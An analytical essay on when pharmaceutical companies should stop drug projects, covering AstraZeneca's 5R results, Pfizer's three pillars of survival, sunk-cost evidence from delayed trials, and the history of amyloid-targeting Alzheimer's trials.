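None of the five questions is a kill criterion by itself, since a team can answer each with "probably" and carry on. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, proposes a stricter version for another class of drugs. It scores a project from 0 to 2 on each of five weighted axes and advances it if the weighted total is at least 75 out of 100. A project that scores zero on an axis worth 25 points and full marks on the rest would still reach 75. The review therefore adds a rule that a zero on any of three critical axes stops the project, whatever its total.

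### From 4% to 19%

In January 2018 AstraZeneca reported that 19% of its candidates made it from nomination, when the company picks a molecule for development, to the end of Phase III in 2012 to 2016, up from 4% in 2005 to 2010. Pangalos led the study, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018), so the head of the unit was reporting on his own reform.

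AstraZeneca had announced a recovery before. An executive who joined in January 2005 to fix its development problems described that effort in the Pharmaceutical Executive article *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca*. The years that followed were the ones Cook and colleagues later judged so poor.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Three phases of trials take more than six years on average, so hardly any drug nominated in 2012 could have finished Phase III by 2016. The 19% must largely combine pass rates from different drugs at different stages, and most drugs that finished Phase III in these years would have been nominated under the old system. Pangalos also told Bloomberg that he had closed about half of the company's projects after he arrived. Any he closed in 2011 fall between the two periods and may not be counted as failures in either.

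The small number of projects makes the comparison even less certain. If 40 projects had reached a Phase II decision in the earlier period, a 15% pass rate would mean that six passed. Three more passes would have raised the overall success rate by half.

AstraZeneca's reforms had no control group, and they followed an unusually bad run, when some improvement was likely anyway. Chancellor's figures show success rates across the industry falling over roughly the same years. But IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity* lists Pfizer and Lilly alongside AstraZeneca among companies that have reported impressive gains. Several methods may work, or companies may mostly publish when their numbers go up.

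AstraZeneca made other changes too. A new chief executive arrived in 2012 and cut research back to fewer areas. The share of its pipeline that used precision medicine, which matches drugs to patients with diagnostic tests, rose from 10% in 2009 to 90%. That alone could have made a large difference. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020) cites a study of 1,079 cancer drugs in which 24% of those developed with biomarkers succeeded, against 6% of the others. Precision medicine falls under the framework's "right patient" question, so it counts in the framework's favour, but that one question of the five may account for most of the improvement. Filipova and colleagues also point out that the company changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of its preclinical tests.

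Another objection, made in BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), is that the data came from well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a harder test. It is easier to show that a target is right when other companies have already succeeded with it.

Some evidence suggests that the reform itself helped. Krol reports that by 2014 AstraZeneca's Phase II pass rate had risen and its Phase I pass rate had fallen. Stricter early decisions should produce this combination, whereas luck could have raised both rates. AstraZeneca probably got better at choosing drugs, but no one can say how much of the fivefold rise the framework caused.

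At the higher success rate, AstraZeneca would produce more drugs than before unless it cut its candidates by more than 79%. At 4%, 100 candidates yield four successes, while at 19%, 21 candidates yield the same four. Accounts of the cuts differ. Pangalos put them at "about half", which would leave AstraZeneca with more than twice as many successes as before. *Pharmacological Approaches to Hearing Loss* reports that only 76 of 287 small-molecule programmes continued, or 26%, which would leave it with only slightly more.

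There is little later data. AstraZeneca was still quoting the 19% figure in 2021. An online article, *Big Pharma Productivity Frameworks* (2022), gives 23%, against an industry average of 14%. In its results for 2025, AstraZeneca (2025) announced 16 positive Phase III trials that year, but calculating a success rate also requires the total number of trials. Pangalos was cautious in 2018, calling the improvement "a blip" that would need another five or ten years to be convincing.

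### Pfizer's three conditions

A project can also fail without anyone learning whether its target was right. Pfizer's scientists looked into this in a review, published in 2012, of 44 programmes that had reached a Phase II decision between 2005 and 2009. Zhu (2021), in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, explains the three conditions they arrived at, which they called the "three pillars of survival":

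- **Exposure:** enough of the drug reaches the place where it has to act, for long enough.
- **Binding:** the drug attaches to its target there.
- **Activity:** the binding changes what the target does.

Researchers can often check these in small trials. For a drug that acts on the brain, they can measure its concentration in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, use a scan to see how much of the target it occupies, and record the brain's electrical activity to look for an effect.

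For 43% of the 44 programmes, Pfizer's scientists couldn't tell whether the trial had tested the drug's mechanism adequately. Kelly and West write that nearly all of the terminated programmes had failed to test it adequately, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. They report that 32% of the programmes had a positive result, which leaves 30 that didn't, and 43% of 44 is only 19.

| Evidence for the three conditions | Programmes | Advanced to Phase III |
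|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| In between | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| None or only partial | 12 | 0 |

The middle row is Pfizer's totals minus the other two rows. If the evidence made no difference, a split as uneven as eight programmes advancing from the top group and none from the bottom would occur by chance about once in 500 times. But Pfizer's managers decided which programmes advanced to Phase III, and they may have favoured those with good evidence. Well-understood targets are also easier to measure and may be more likely to work. Zhu warns that activity in the body doesn't guarantee benefit to patients. Six of the 14 programmes that met all three conditions still didn't advance.

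### A failed idea or an untested one

Those six failures are the most informative, provided they stopped for lack of efficacy. If a drug reached its target, bound to it and changed the target's activity, but patients got no better, the result counts against the idea that acting on that target helps. Lilly's painkiller LY545694, which worked in healthy volunteers but not in patients, is a likely example.

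BNC210, a drug for post-traumatic stress disorder, did no better than a placebo in a Phase II trial, in this case because too little of it got into the body, according to *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder*. This was a good reason to change or drop that version of the drug, but it provides little evidence about the target. *Mechanism-Matched Pharmacology of Resistance in EGFR-Mutant NSCLC*, a 2026 review of lung cancer drugs, treats this distinction as a rule: inadequate exposure can stop a company from pursuing a target, but it doesn't lower the review's rating of the evidence for that target.

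A failed trial is stronger evidence against an idea when the team knows that the drug reached and affected its target. As a rough illustration, suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right. A trial in which the drug reaches and affects its target will succeed 80% of the time if the idea is right and 5% of the time, by luck, if it is wrong. If such a trial fails, the chance that the idea is right drops to 8%. If the drug never reached its target, the trial had a 5% chance of success either way, so the estimate stays at 30%. If nobody measured whether the drug got there, and the team thinks the chances are even, the estimate falls only to 21%, and the company has paid for a whole trial but is still unsure whether to give up.

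The distinction can also become an excuse. After almost any failure, a team can say the dose was too low or the patients were wrong for the trial. This problem recurs with Alzheimer's drugs. Lilly's X32 team did the reverse, arguing that a low dose in the brain would be enough. In both cases, the team chooses its standard after seeing the result.

Zhu recommends fixing the smallest effect that would count as activity before the study begins, and a company could also set minimum levels of exposure and binding in advance. It might decide, for example, that a fair test requires the drug to occupy 80% of its target throughout the day. If the drug reaches that level and patients don't improve, the company drops the target. If the drug doesn't reach it, the company drops the molecule and decides whether to try another one against the same target. The company would also need to limit how many molecules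 it will try, or it could keep paying for new ones without ever testing the idea.

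## Delayed clinical trials: how sunk costs and sponsors keep projects going

A company can be right to finish developing a doubtful drug that is already in late development, even if it wishes it had never started the project. Lilly, however, probably kept X32 going too long.

### When it makes sense to continue

Suppose a project costs 10 and will be worth 40 if it succeeds. The company should continue if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the remaining cost. Before it has spent anything, the chance has to be above 25%, since a quarter of 40 is 10. Once it has spent 6, it has only 4 left to pay, so any chance above 10% is enough. If bad news then cuts the chance from 30% to 15%, the company should still finish the project, although it wouldn't have been worth starting at 15%.

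The 6 is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, a 2025 paper, gives the standard economic advice to ignore such costs and consider only future costs and benefits. People can get this wrong in both directions. A manager who can't bear to waste the 6 might continue at a 5% chance of success, paying 4 for something worth 2 on average. Another might insist that the project earn back the full 10 and stop it at a 20% chance, even though finishing it would cost 4 and bring in 8 on average.

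The remaining cost should include whatever the same money and people could achieve elsewhere. If spending the remaining 4 on a different project would bring in 8 on average, the current project needs a chance of success above 20% rather than 10%.

The rule for starting a project also changes if the company can stop partway. Suppose the first 6 of the cost pays for a test that shows for certain whether the project will succeed. The company then pays the last 4 only if the test shows success, so with a chance of success *p* its expected cost is 6 + 4*p*. This is less than the expected value, 40*p*, whenever *p* is above about 17%. Being able to stop makes more projects worth starting, but only if the company actually stops when the test shows the project will fail.

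Drug companies can seldom argue that they are nearly finished, because the last trials cost the most. Under the costs Lilly's managers assumed, a drug that has completed Phases I and II has cost $55 million and still needs $190 million for Phase III and the regulator's review. If the drug would be worth $1 billion once approved, and ignoring the option to stop, the chance of success needed to justify the remaining cost falls only from 24.5% before Phase I to 19% after Phase II.

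### Trials that ran late

*Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024), since accepted by the *Review of Financial Studies*, found that companies were more willing to continue a drug project after a trial finished late. A past delay should, if anything, make them slightly less willing, because it doesn't make the next trial any cheaper and it uses up some of the drug's patent life, which lowers the drug's value.

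They assembled 11,228 projects run by US-based companies, each pairing a drug with a disease, that had completed a Phase I or Phase II trial between 1991 and 2020. They left out trials that missed their endpoints, so that a company's decision to stop wouldn't simply reflect a bad result. They counted a project as stopped if the company had ended it, if their database recorded no development for over three years, or if it had stayed in one phase for much longer than usual. By this definition, companies stopped 31% of the projects before the next phase.

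A company that registers a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website, has to say when it expects to finish. Guenzel and Liu measured delay as the gap between this first estimate and the actual completion date for the 9,448 projects they could match to the registry. The median delay was three months, but the average was nearly a year, partly because some delays were very long. About 15% of trials finished early.

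Companies were less likely to stop projects that had run late. An extra delay of one standard deviation, about two years, lowered the chance of termination by 4.4 percentage points, from 31% to just under 27%. The figure barely changed when Guenzel and Liu controlled for differences between companies, diseases and phases, or for trial size and the number of competing drugs.

The median delay lowers the chance of termination by only 0.6 percentage points, so most decisions to continue must have had other causes. The study measured this effect in projects that had met their endpoints, so it doesn't show how companies treat drugs that have plainly failed.

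### Whether the delay was the cause

Guenzel and Liu found no significant link between delay and the number of doses tested, expected sales or the rate of life-threatening reactions during the trial. Delay also did not track a commercial database's estimates of each drug's chance of approval. These checks matter because a team would have a good reason to continue if the delay came with something that made the project better. For example, a team that tests several doses might take longer and learn more.

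Guenzel and Liu also looked for delays that had nothing to do with the drug. A hospital can handle only so many trials at once, and when other trials start nearby, it becomes harder to recruit patients, find staff and get time on equipment. For each trial, they calculated how much the number of trial participants around each site had grown between the trial's first year and its last, relative to that area's average. They used the largest increase at any site, because a trial can't finish until its last site does. A one-standard-deviation increase in crowding delayed a trial by close to four months. When they used only the part of the delay that crowding predicted, the effect of delay on termination was about as large as before.

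This method, which economists call an instrumental variable, works only if crowding affects the decision to continue through delay alone. Crowded areas might have better hospitals, which would produce more convincing data, but the researchers found no meaningful link between crowding and 26 measures of hospital quality. A promising new field might also attract many trials at once and make every drug in it look more valuable. The result still held when they counted only crowding caused by trials in unrelated diseases.

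The crowding measure is still less independent of the delay than it should be, because it runs to the year in which the trial finished. If sites generally get busier over time, a trial that is late for any reason will show more crowding. The study also includes only completed trials. A company may give up on a late trial if it has little faith in the drug, in which case the late trials that do finish will tend to be ones the company already favoured. Using crowding doesn't solve this, since a company can also give up on a trial that a busy hospital is holding up. Guenzel and Liu answer that the results hold within the same company and disease area, and that delay is unrelated to every measure of quality they could find, but they accept that they can't rule this explanation out.

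A separate test used exchange rates. Companies usually pay foreign trial sites in local currency, so a fall in the dollar makes a trial more expensive without making it longer. A one-standard-deviation rise in such costs lowered the chance of termination by 1.75 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned countries to trials at random. A weaker dollar also raises the value of future sales abroad, which could explain some of this result. Still, unplanned time and unplanned spending both went with fewer terminations, which would be quite a coincidence if past costs had no influence.

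### Past costs and personal responsibility

A company might hold on to a project that has gone over budget for at least three reasons. People may treat money already spent as a reason to spend more, they may be protecting a reputation, or they may have nothing else to work on. Past spending could sway anyone who knows about it, even a newcomer. Concern for a reputation should mostly affect whoever backed the project, and a lack of alternatives should matter most in companies with few drugs.

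The psychologist Barry Staw tried to separate the first two in a 1976 laboratory experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Some participants chose a hypothetical research project themselves, while others took over someone else's choice. Those who had made the original choice committed to it more strongly, and bad news about the project increased their commitment. If participants had only been misjudging past costs, it would not have mattered who made the first choice.

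Staw's experiment has not replicated well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists two attempts, one from 2021 that failed and one from 2022 with mixed results. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* raises a wider doubt about written scenarios, because different stories may prompt different motives. The experiment is therefore useful for forming hypotheses about drug companies, but it is poor evidence of how they behave.

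Guenzel and Liu found a similar pattern in real decisions. The effect of a delay was about twice as large when the chief executive who led the company at the start of the trial was still there at the end. A chief executive in this position is a sponsor, in the sense of someone who has the power to keep a project going and a stake in its survival. (In clinical trials the word usually means the company responsible for the trial.)

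The difference between the two groups is a little uncertain, because a gap this large would turn up about 6% of the time even if it made no difference whether the chief executive stayed or left. Long delays also give a chief executive more time to leave, so the trials with a new chief executive probably differed in other ways too. About half of the effect remained after the chief executive changed, which could mean that newcomers also misjudge past costs, or that other sponsors, such as the project's own leader, had stayed.

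Marius Guenzel had found the same thing in company takeovers. His study *In Too Deep* (2025), summarised on his Wharton faculty page, covers mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the binding agreement and completion, the buyer pays more for the same business. Buyers who had paid more for this reason were less likely to sell the business later. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of cost increases reduced the rate of sales by 8 to 9%, mainly in years when the chief executive who made the purchase was still in office.

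Researchers can also overestimate a project's chances without giving any weight to past costs. Perignat and Fleming (2022), in *Sunk‐Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, interviewed chemists in industry and universities about how they decide when to stop. They argue that the optimism that helps scientists persist through setbacks also makes it easier to continue when success has become very unlikely. Telling scientists to ignore sunk costs wouldn't help much if they sincerely believe the chance of success is still 30% when it is really 5%.

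### What a sponsor stands to lose

A manager can understand the continuation rule and still break it out of self-interest. Guenzel and Liu illustrate this with a simple model in which good managers tend to finish a phase sooner than bad ones. If everyone knows how good a manager is, a past delay doesn't affect whether that manager continues. If investors don't know, stopping a late project may look like an admission of failure, so the manager has a reason to continue.

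As the model predicts, the effect of delay in their data was larger when more of a chief executive's wealth depended on the company's share price. But it was no stronger among younger chief executives, who have longer careers ahead of them and should worry more about market opinion. Guenzel and Liu infer that private motives, such as not wanting to admit a mistake to oneself, probably matter as well.

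Companies can also create this conflict through how they pay people. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, collected data on managers' pay and on drugs that companies had submitted to the FDA. When a company based pay partly on the progress of its projects, its managers moved more of its own drugs into clinical trials, and the drugs were less promising. This supports what Cook and colleagues said about AstraZeneca judging teams by their number of active compounds. Such incentives may be common, since *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* describes drug project leaders in general as being rewarded for speed.

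The evidence on a drug is often ambiguous enough for such interests to influence the decision. DrugBaron's *managing failure is the key to success*, a post on an industry blog, points out that failure is only occasionally obvious. More often, nobody can be sure whether stopping a project will save millions or throw away a future blockbuster. A sponsor can then keep the project going without hiding anything, by giving more weight to the favourable reading.

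A sponsor can also protect a project before there is any evidence to interpret, by setting loose criteria for success. *How are progression decisions made following external randomised pilot trials?*, a 2022 interview study, looked at small trials that researchers run to find out whether a larger one is feasible. Some interviewees acknowledged that loose criteria are tempting because moving on to the larger trial helps the lead researcher's career. One lead researcher pointed out that someone who passes too easy a test may then struggle for years with a trial that should never have started. A written threshold can therefore fail as a kill criterion if the person who sets it benefits from passing it.

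### Nothing else to work on

A small company with one drug might hold on to it for other reasons. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) compared young companies that had never successfully developed a drug with large, established ones, using a sample of 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs then did worse and were less likely to win approval.

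The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein see a conflict between shareholders and managers who don't want to give up their only viable drug, whereas managers at companies with several drugs are more willing to drop a weak one. Under the continuation rule, a team with no other project gives up little by carrying on, because its time has no better use inside the company. The company could put the cash to better use by returning it to shareholders, but then the managers might have no company left to run.

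Inexperience could explain part of the difference. A company that has never developed a drug may misread its Phase I results, and having a second drug wouldn't prevent that. The link with cash is harder to explain by inexperience, unless the companies with the most money were also the worst at judging their drugs.

Guenzel and Liu's result doesn't depend on companies having few projects. The average company in their sample had 136 projects under development, and the effect was nearly the same among companies with more than ten. It also held when Guenzel and Liu controlled for whether a company was short of money.

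Large companies therefore seem to have their own reasons for continuing failing projects. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, discuss the barriers to earlier decisions to stop a drug. McMeekin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, cite that article for their view that large drug companies are notoriously bad at ending failing projects. They say this is partly why outsourcing research appealed to large companies, which believed that outsiders would make better decisions about when to stop. Guedj and Scharfstein's results suggest that this belief was mistaken when the outsiders had only one drug.

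The three causes call for different responses. Someone who gives weight to past costs may benefit from a calculation that leaves them out. If the decision-maker's reputation is at stake, the company could give the decision to somebody else. But an independent reviewer can't do much for a team that has no other work to go to. Chorus avoided this problem by having its staff work on several drugs at once.

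### How much of the commitment is excessive

Guenzel and Liu examined whether delays hurt the rest of a company's work. A one-year delay caused by crowding was followed by about one fewer new project in the next year, compared with a median of four. Nearly all of the drop was in projects aimed at other diseases. They conclude that companies' commitment to delayed projects displaces new ones.

The paper's numbers make this doubtful. A three-month delay makes a company 0.6 points more likely to continue the delayed project. At that rate, a one-year delay makes it only about 2.4 points more likely, which can hardly make the company lose a whole new project. A likelier explanation is that the delay itself used up money and staff, regardless of what the company decided afterwards.

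Patients may also have gained from some of the extra persistence. Among orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases that often have no other treatment, a six-month delay caused by crowding raised the chance of eventual approval by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of just over 10%. Some of the drugs that companies kept because of a delay therefore worked well enough for the FDA to approve them, and dropping those drugs would have been false kills.

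The size of this effect is hard to believe. For projects in general, six months of delay adds about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of continuing, so approvals couldn't rise by 1.5 points even if every extra drug succeeded. Companies may be much more sensitive to delay when they decide about orphan drugs, or the estimate may be too high.

Guenzel and Liu also checked whether delay led companies to launch less safe drugs. Each extra month of delay was associated with about 1% more reports of harmful reactions after launch, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

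"Excess" commitment here means that companies treat late projects more generously than punctual ones of apparently equal quality. If a company continues a late drug and stops a punctual one with the same prospects because of that difference in timing, one of the two decisions is probably a mistake, but the comparison doesn't show which. For some orphan drugs, the mistake seems to have been stopping the punctual one. The companies may have had sound business reasons to stop, since approval doesn't prove that finishing these drugs was profitable, but patients with no other treatment would have lost a drug that worked.

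## Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid: when a failed trial changes the theory

Drug companies have spent more than twenty years testing Alzheimer's drugs that act on amyloid, a protein fragment that builds up in patients' brains. Most of these drugs failed. After each failure, researchers had to decide whether to give up the drug or the theory behind it, and for a long time they dropped the drug and kept the theory. Two later drugs slowed the disease slightly, which makes it hard to say whether the companies should have stopped sooner.

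### The hypothesis and its predictions

John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis in 1992. They wrote that amyloid deposits, called plaques, were "the causative agent of Alzheimer's pathology", according to *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer’s Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline*. The rest of the disease, including dementia and the tangles of another protein, tau, was supposed to follow from the plaques. Their main evidence was that patients' brains were full of plaques and that some families' inherited Alzheimer's seemed to come from a mutation affecting how the body makes amyloid.

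*Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* (Costa and Liloia, 2025) draws two predictions from the amyloid hypothesis. People with a lot of amyloid should have cognitive decline or develop it later, and drugs that reduce amyloid should slow the disease. The first prediction looks doubtful. In a Mayo Clinic study, over 60% of people older than 85 had significant amyloid, but fewer than 10% developed dementia. Defenders reply that amyloid builds up for many years before symptoms appear, so some people die before they have any. That reply is hard to refute by observation alone, so drug trials are the better test.

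Animal experiments had suggested that the drugs would work. When researchers suppressed BACE1, an enzyme needed to make amyloid, symptoms in animals reversed dramatically. But Pritchard (2008), in *Risk in CNS drug discovery*, warned that animal models of Alzheimer's were poor predictors of how drugs would work in people. He expected trials in patients to show within a few years whether amyloid drugs were better than the alternatives, though the first clear success took another 14 years.

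### The trials

About 24,000 people took part in the late-stage trials below.

| Drug and year of result | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semagacestat, 2010 | Over 2,600 in two trials | Stopped early; patients did worse than on placebo |
| Solanezumab, 2012 | 2,052 in two trials | No benefit on the main measures |
| Solanezumab, 2016 | 2,129 with mild dementia | No significant benefit |
| Verubecestat, 2017–18 | 1,958 with dementia; 1,454 at an earlier stage | No benefit; faster decline at the earlier stage on the higher dose |
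| Lanabecestat, 2018 | 3,940 in two trials | Stopped as unlikely to succeed |
| Aducanumab, 2019 | 3,285 in two trials | 22% slower decline in one trial, none in the other |
| Lecanemab, 2022 | About 1,800 | 27% slower decline |
| Gantenerumab, 2022 | 1,965 in two trials | No significant benefit |
| Solanezumab, 2023 | 1,169 without symptoms | No benefit |
| Donanemab, 2023 | 1,736 | 35% slower decline in patients with less tau |

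Semagacestat and the BACE inhibitors reduce the amount of amyloid the body makes. Lilly's semagacestat blocked the enzyme gamma-secretase. Patients on the higher dose lost more of their ability to manage daily life than patients on placebo, and they had more skin cancers. Researchers pointed out that gamma-secretase cuts many other proteins, including some that cells need to grow normally, so the harm might have had nothing to do with amyloid.

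If that was right, blocking a different enzyme should have been safer and might have helped. Merck tested this with verubecestat, which inhibits BACE1 and cut the amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60%. It didn't help people with mild to moderate dementia. Merck was already running a second trial in people with memory problems but not yet dementia, which could test whether the treatment had come too late. Those on the higher dose declined faster than those on placebo. AstraZeneca and Lilly then stopped developing their joint BACE inhibitor, lanabecestat.

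Some researchers now suggest that a lower dose, given earlier, could reduce amyloid without the harm. A trial could test this idea, but until someone runs one, it is only a reason to keep the theory despite these results.

**Solanezumab.** Lilly's antibody solanezumab binds to amyloid so that the body can clear it. When the first two trials failed, there were two good reasons to suspect that Lilly had chosen the wrong patients. About a quarter of the patients with mild disease whose amyloid had been measured had little of it, and patients with mild disease seemed to decline about a third more slowly on the drug.

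Lilly ran a third trial only in patients with mild disease, all with confirmed amyloid. The treated group declined 0.8 points less on a 90-point test, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and Lilly stopped developing the drug for people with dementia.

Researchers were already testing solanezumab in people who had amyloid but no symptoms, and they quadrupled the dose partway through. After about four and a half years, it still hadn't helped. *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups* reports that a separate set of computerised tests from the same trial also showed no difference between the drug and placebo.

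That left the possibility that solanezumab targeted the wrong form of amyloid. It binds to single amyloid molecules, whereas plaques are many molecules stuck together. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) reports that amyloid kept rising in both groups and rose only 7.7 centiloids less in the treated group. (On the centiloid scale, 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 of a patient with Alzheimer's.) The trial was therefore a fair test of solanezumab before symptoms appear, but not of clearing plaques at that stage.

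Biogen's antibody aducanumab clears amyloid plaques. The company ran two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and decided in advance to stop both if the interim data gave each less than a 20% chance of success. In March 2019 the data met that criterion, and Biogen stopped both trials.

By then more patients had finished the trials. Biogen analysed the larger dataset and found that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, the same dose did not slow decline. The stopping rule had pooled the two trials' results on the assumption that the drug would work about equally well in both, so a failure in one could hide a success in the other.

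Biogen blamed the dose, which it had raised for some patients partway through. More patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE had received the full amount. The brain scans fit this explanation, since amyloid fell by 64 centiloids in EMERGE and 54 in ENGAGE, relative to placebo. But Biogen offered it after seeing which trial had worked, and Costa and Liloia cite a reanalysis that found the evidence for the drug weak or even negative.

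In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab against the advice of its expert panel, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. In doing so, the FDA assumed much of what the trials were supposed to test. It also required another trial, which could have shown whether the full dose worked, but Biogen dropped both the drug and the trial in 2024.

**Lecanemab**, an antibody from Eisai and Biogen, came close to being a false kill. *Therapeutic Advances in Targeting the Amyloid-β Pathway for Alzheimer’s Disease* describes its Phase II trial in 856 people. The target at 12 months was an 80% probability that the drug slowed decline by more than 25%, but the result was 64%. The trial continued, and at 18 months patients on the highest dose had declined 26 to 47% more slowly, depending on the scale.

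In Phase III, lecanemab slowed decline by 24% on the scale used for the Phase II target. The early test was probably accurate, since the drug's real effect seems to be close to 25%. But a test that requires an 80% probability of exceeding 25% will reject a drug with an effect of exactly 25% about four times in five. If Eisai was willing to sell a drug that slowed decline by 25%, the threshold was too strict.

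Roche's gantenerumab also cleared plaques but failed. *Examining amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint through latent class analysis* notes that it removed only part of the amyloid. If that was why it failed, an antibody that removed more should do better, and Lilly's donanemab did. That prediction wasn't very risky, because donanemab had already done well in a smaller trial.

### Does clearing more amyloid help more?

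Santos and da Silva report the share of treated patients whose amyloid fell to a level doctors would consider normal. The table below compares that share with the drug's effect on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning on which a higher score is worse.

| Trial | Reached a normal amyloid level | Decline avoided, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 27% | 0.19 |
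| Gantenerumab, first trial | 28% | 0.31 |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 31% | −0.03 |
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 48% | 0.39 |
| Lecanemab | 67% | 0.45 |
| Donanemab, patients with less tau | 80% | 0.67 |

The three trials in which the most patients reached a normal amyloid level had the three largest effects. This is the best evidence in the record that clearing plaques slows the disease, but it isn't conclusive because the trials defined a normal level differently, ran for different lengths of time and enrolled different patients. The pattern is also weaker if one compares the trials by the average amount of amyloid removed. In its first trial, gantenerumab removed 66 centiloids relative to placebo, more than lecanemab's 59, so defenders of the amyloid theory have to argue that the level patients end up at matters more than how much amyloid they lose.

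Side effects may have inflated some of the results, but they can't easily explain why some drugs did better than others. Antibodies that clear plaques can cause swelling in the brain, and patients or doctors who learn of the swelling may guess who is on the drug and rate those patients' condition more generously. But about a quarter of patients on gantenerumab had swelling, twice the share on lecanemab, and gantenerumab helped less.

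### Revision and unfalsifiable reframing

Pfizer's review showed that a trial can fail without testing the idea behind the drug, so researchers who blame the dose, the patients or the timing instead of the theory are sometimes right.

Unfalsifiable reframing means changing a claim after a failed test so that the failure no longer counts, without proposing a new test the claim could fail. Legitimate revision also changes the claim, but the new version can be tested and could fail. Lilly's explanation for solanezumab's first failure was a legitimate revision. It implied that the drug would work in people with mild dementia and confirmed amyloid. Lilly paid for a trial in over 2,000 of them, and when that also failed, it stopped pursuing the drug for those patients.

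| Explanation | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patients (solanezumab) | Benefit in mild dementia with confirmed amyloid | Failed |
| Wrong enzyme (semagacestat) | Benefit from BACE inhibitors | Failed |
| Too late (solanezumab, verubecestat) | Benefit from earlier treatment | Failed for both drugs |
| Wrong dose (aducanumab) | Benefit in a new trial at the full dose | Biogen ended the trial |
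| Wrong form of amyloid (solanezumab) | Benefit from clearing plaques | Modest success |
| Too little cleared (gantenerumab) | More benefit from clearing more | Donanemab fits |
| Wrong dose (BACE inhibitors) | Benefit from a low dose given early | No large trial yet |

By this standard, the amyloid researchers did better than their reputation suggests. Most of their explanations led to a prediction, and someone usually funded a trial to test it. In some cases the new trial had started before the old one failed, which makes it harder to argue that the explanation was invented to excuse the failure. A 2022 review also distinguished antibodies that clear plaques well from those that don't, before the lecanemab trial was published.

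But testing each excuse isn't enough if a new one is always available. The number of failures should itself lower confidence in the theory. In a made-up example, the theory starts with a 50% chance of being right, and a drug "works" if it slows decline at all. If the theory is right, each drug has only a 30% chance of working, because the dose, timing or patients may be wrong. If it is wrong, each drug has a 3% chance of seeming to work. Each failure then has a reasonable excuse, but five in a row reduce the theory's chance of being right from 50% to 16%. After a sixth failure and two successes, it would be 93%. The example shows how someone could reasonably have been pessimistic in 2019 and changed their mind by 2023.

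The explanation that treatment started too late is especially awkward because each test of it is more expensive than the last. Researchers moved from people with dementia to people with mild symptoms and then to people with no symptoms, who decline so slowly that a trial has to run for years. If treatment fails there too, someone could propose starting before plaques form, and testing that might take decades. A claim can be testable in principle, but the test can be too slow or expensive to help anyone decide what to fund.

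It therefore helps to ask a team after a failure what result would count against the new version of its claim, who will run the test, and by when. A team that can't answer is probably reframing, whether its theory is about Alzheimer's or AI alignment.

### What a failed trial is worth

London and Kimmelman (2015), in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*, argue that the most valuable product of drug development is information about diseases and how drugs act on them. Theories of disease are often wrong, and trials in people are the only way to confirm or discredit them. On this view, a well-designed trial that fails can be worth running because it tests the theory that led to the drug. Researchers learn nothing from a trial that recruits too few people or has a fatal design flaw. London and Kimmelman cite the amyloid theory, which guided the choice of both drugs and patients,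 as an example.

The failed amyloid trials differ a lot in how much evidence they provide about the theory. Verubecestat greatly reduced amyloid production, so its failure is good evidence that doing so doesn't help people who already have symptoms. Semagacestat's failure is weaker evidence about amyloid, because the drug's effects on other proteins could have hidden a benefit. Solanezumab's first two trials included people who may not have had the disease. The third cost Lilly a great deal and produced no drug, but it settled whether including those people had hidden a benefit.

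London and Kimmelman also explain why outsiders find it hard to learn from failures. For drugs that reached Phase III but were never approved, only 37% of trials had published results. Without seeing all the trials based on a theory, outsiders struggle to tell whether a drug failed because the study was poor or because the theory was wrong.

The argument has limits, though, because a company pays for its own failures while its competitors learn from them for free. A failed trial is also valuable only if its result can change someone's plans. If researchers would have carried on whatever the result, a very expensive trial gave them nothing they intended to use.

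### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to explain when scientists should lose faith in a theory that keeps running into trouble. He thought they should judge a research programme, a series of theories with a shared core. Scientists protect the core by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses around it. The core of the amyloid programme is the claim that amyloid causes Alzheimer's, and its auxiliary hypotheses concern which form of amyloid is toxic, when to treat and how much to remove.

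Lakatos accepted that scientists protect the core of a programme, and judged the programme by what their adjustments achieve. A programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away known results.

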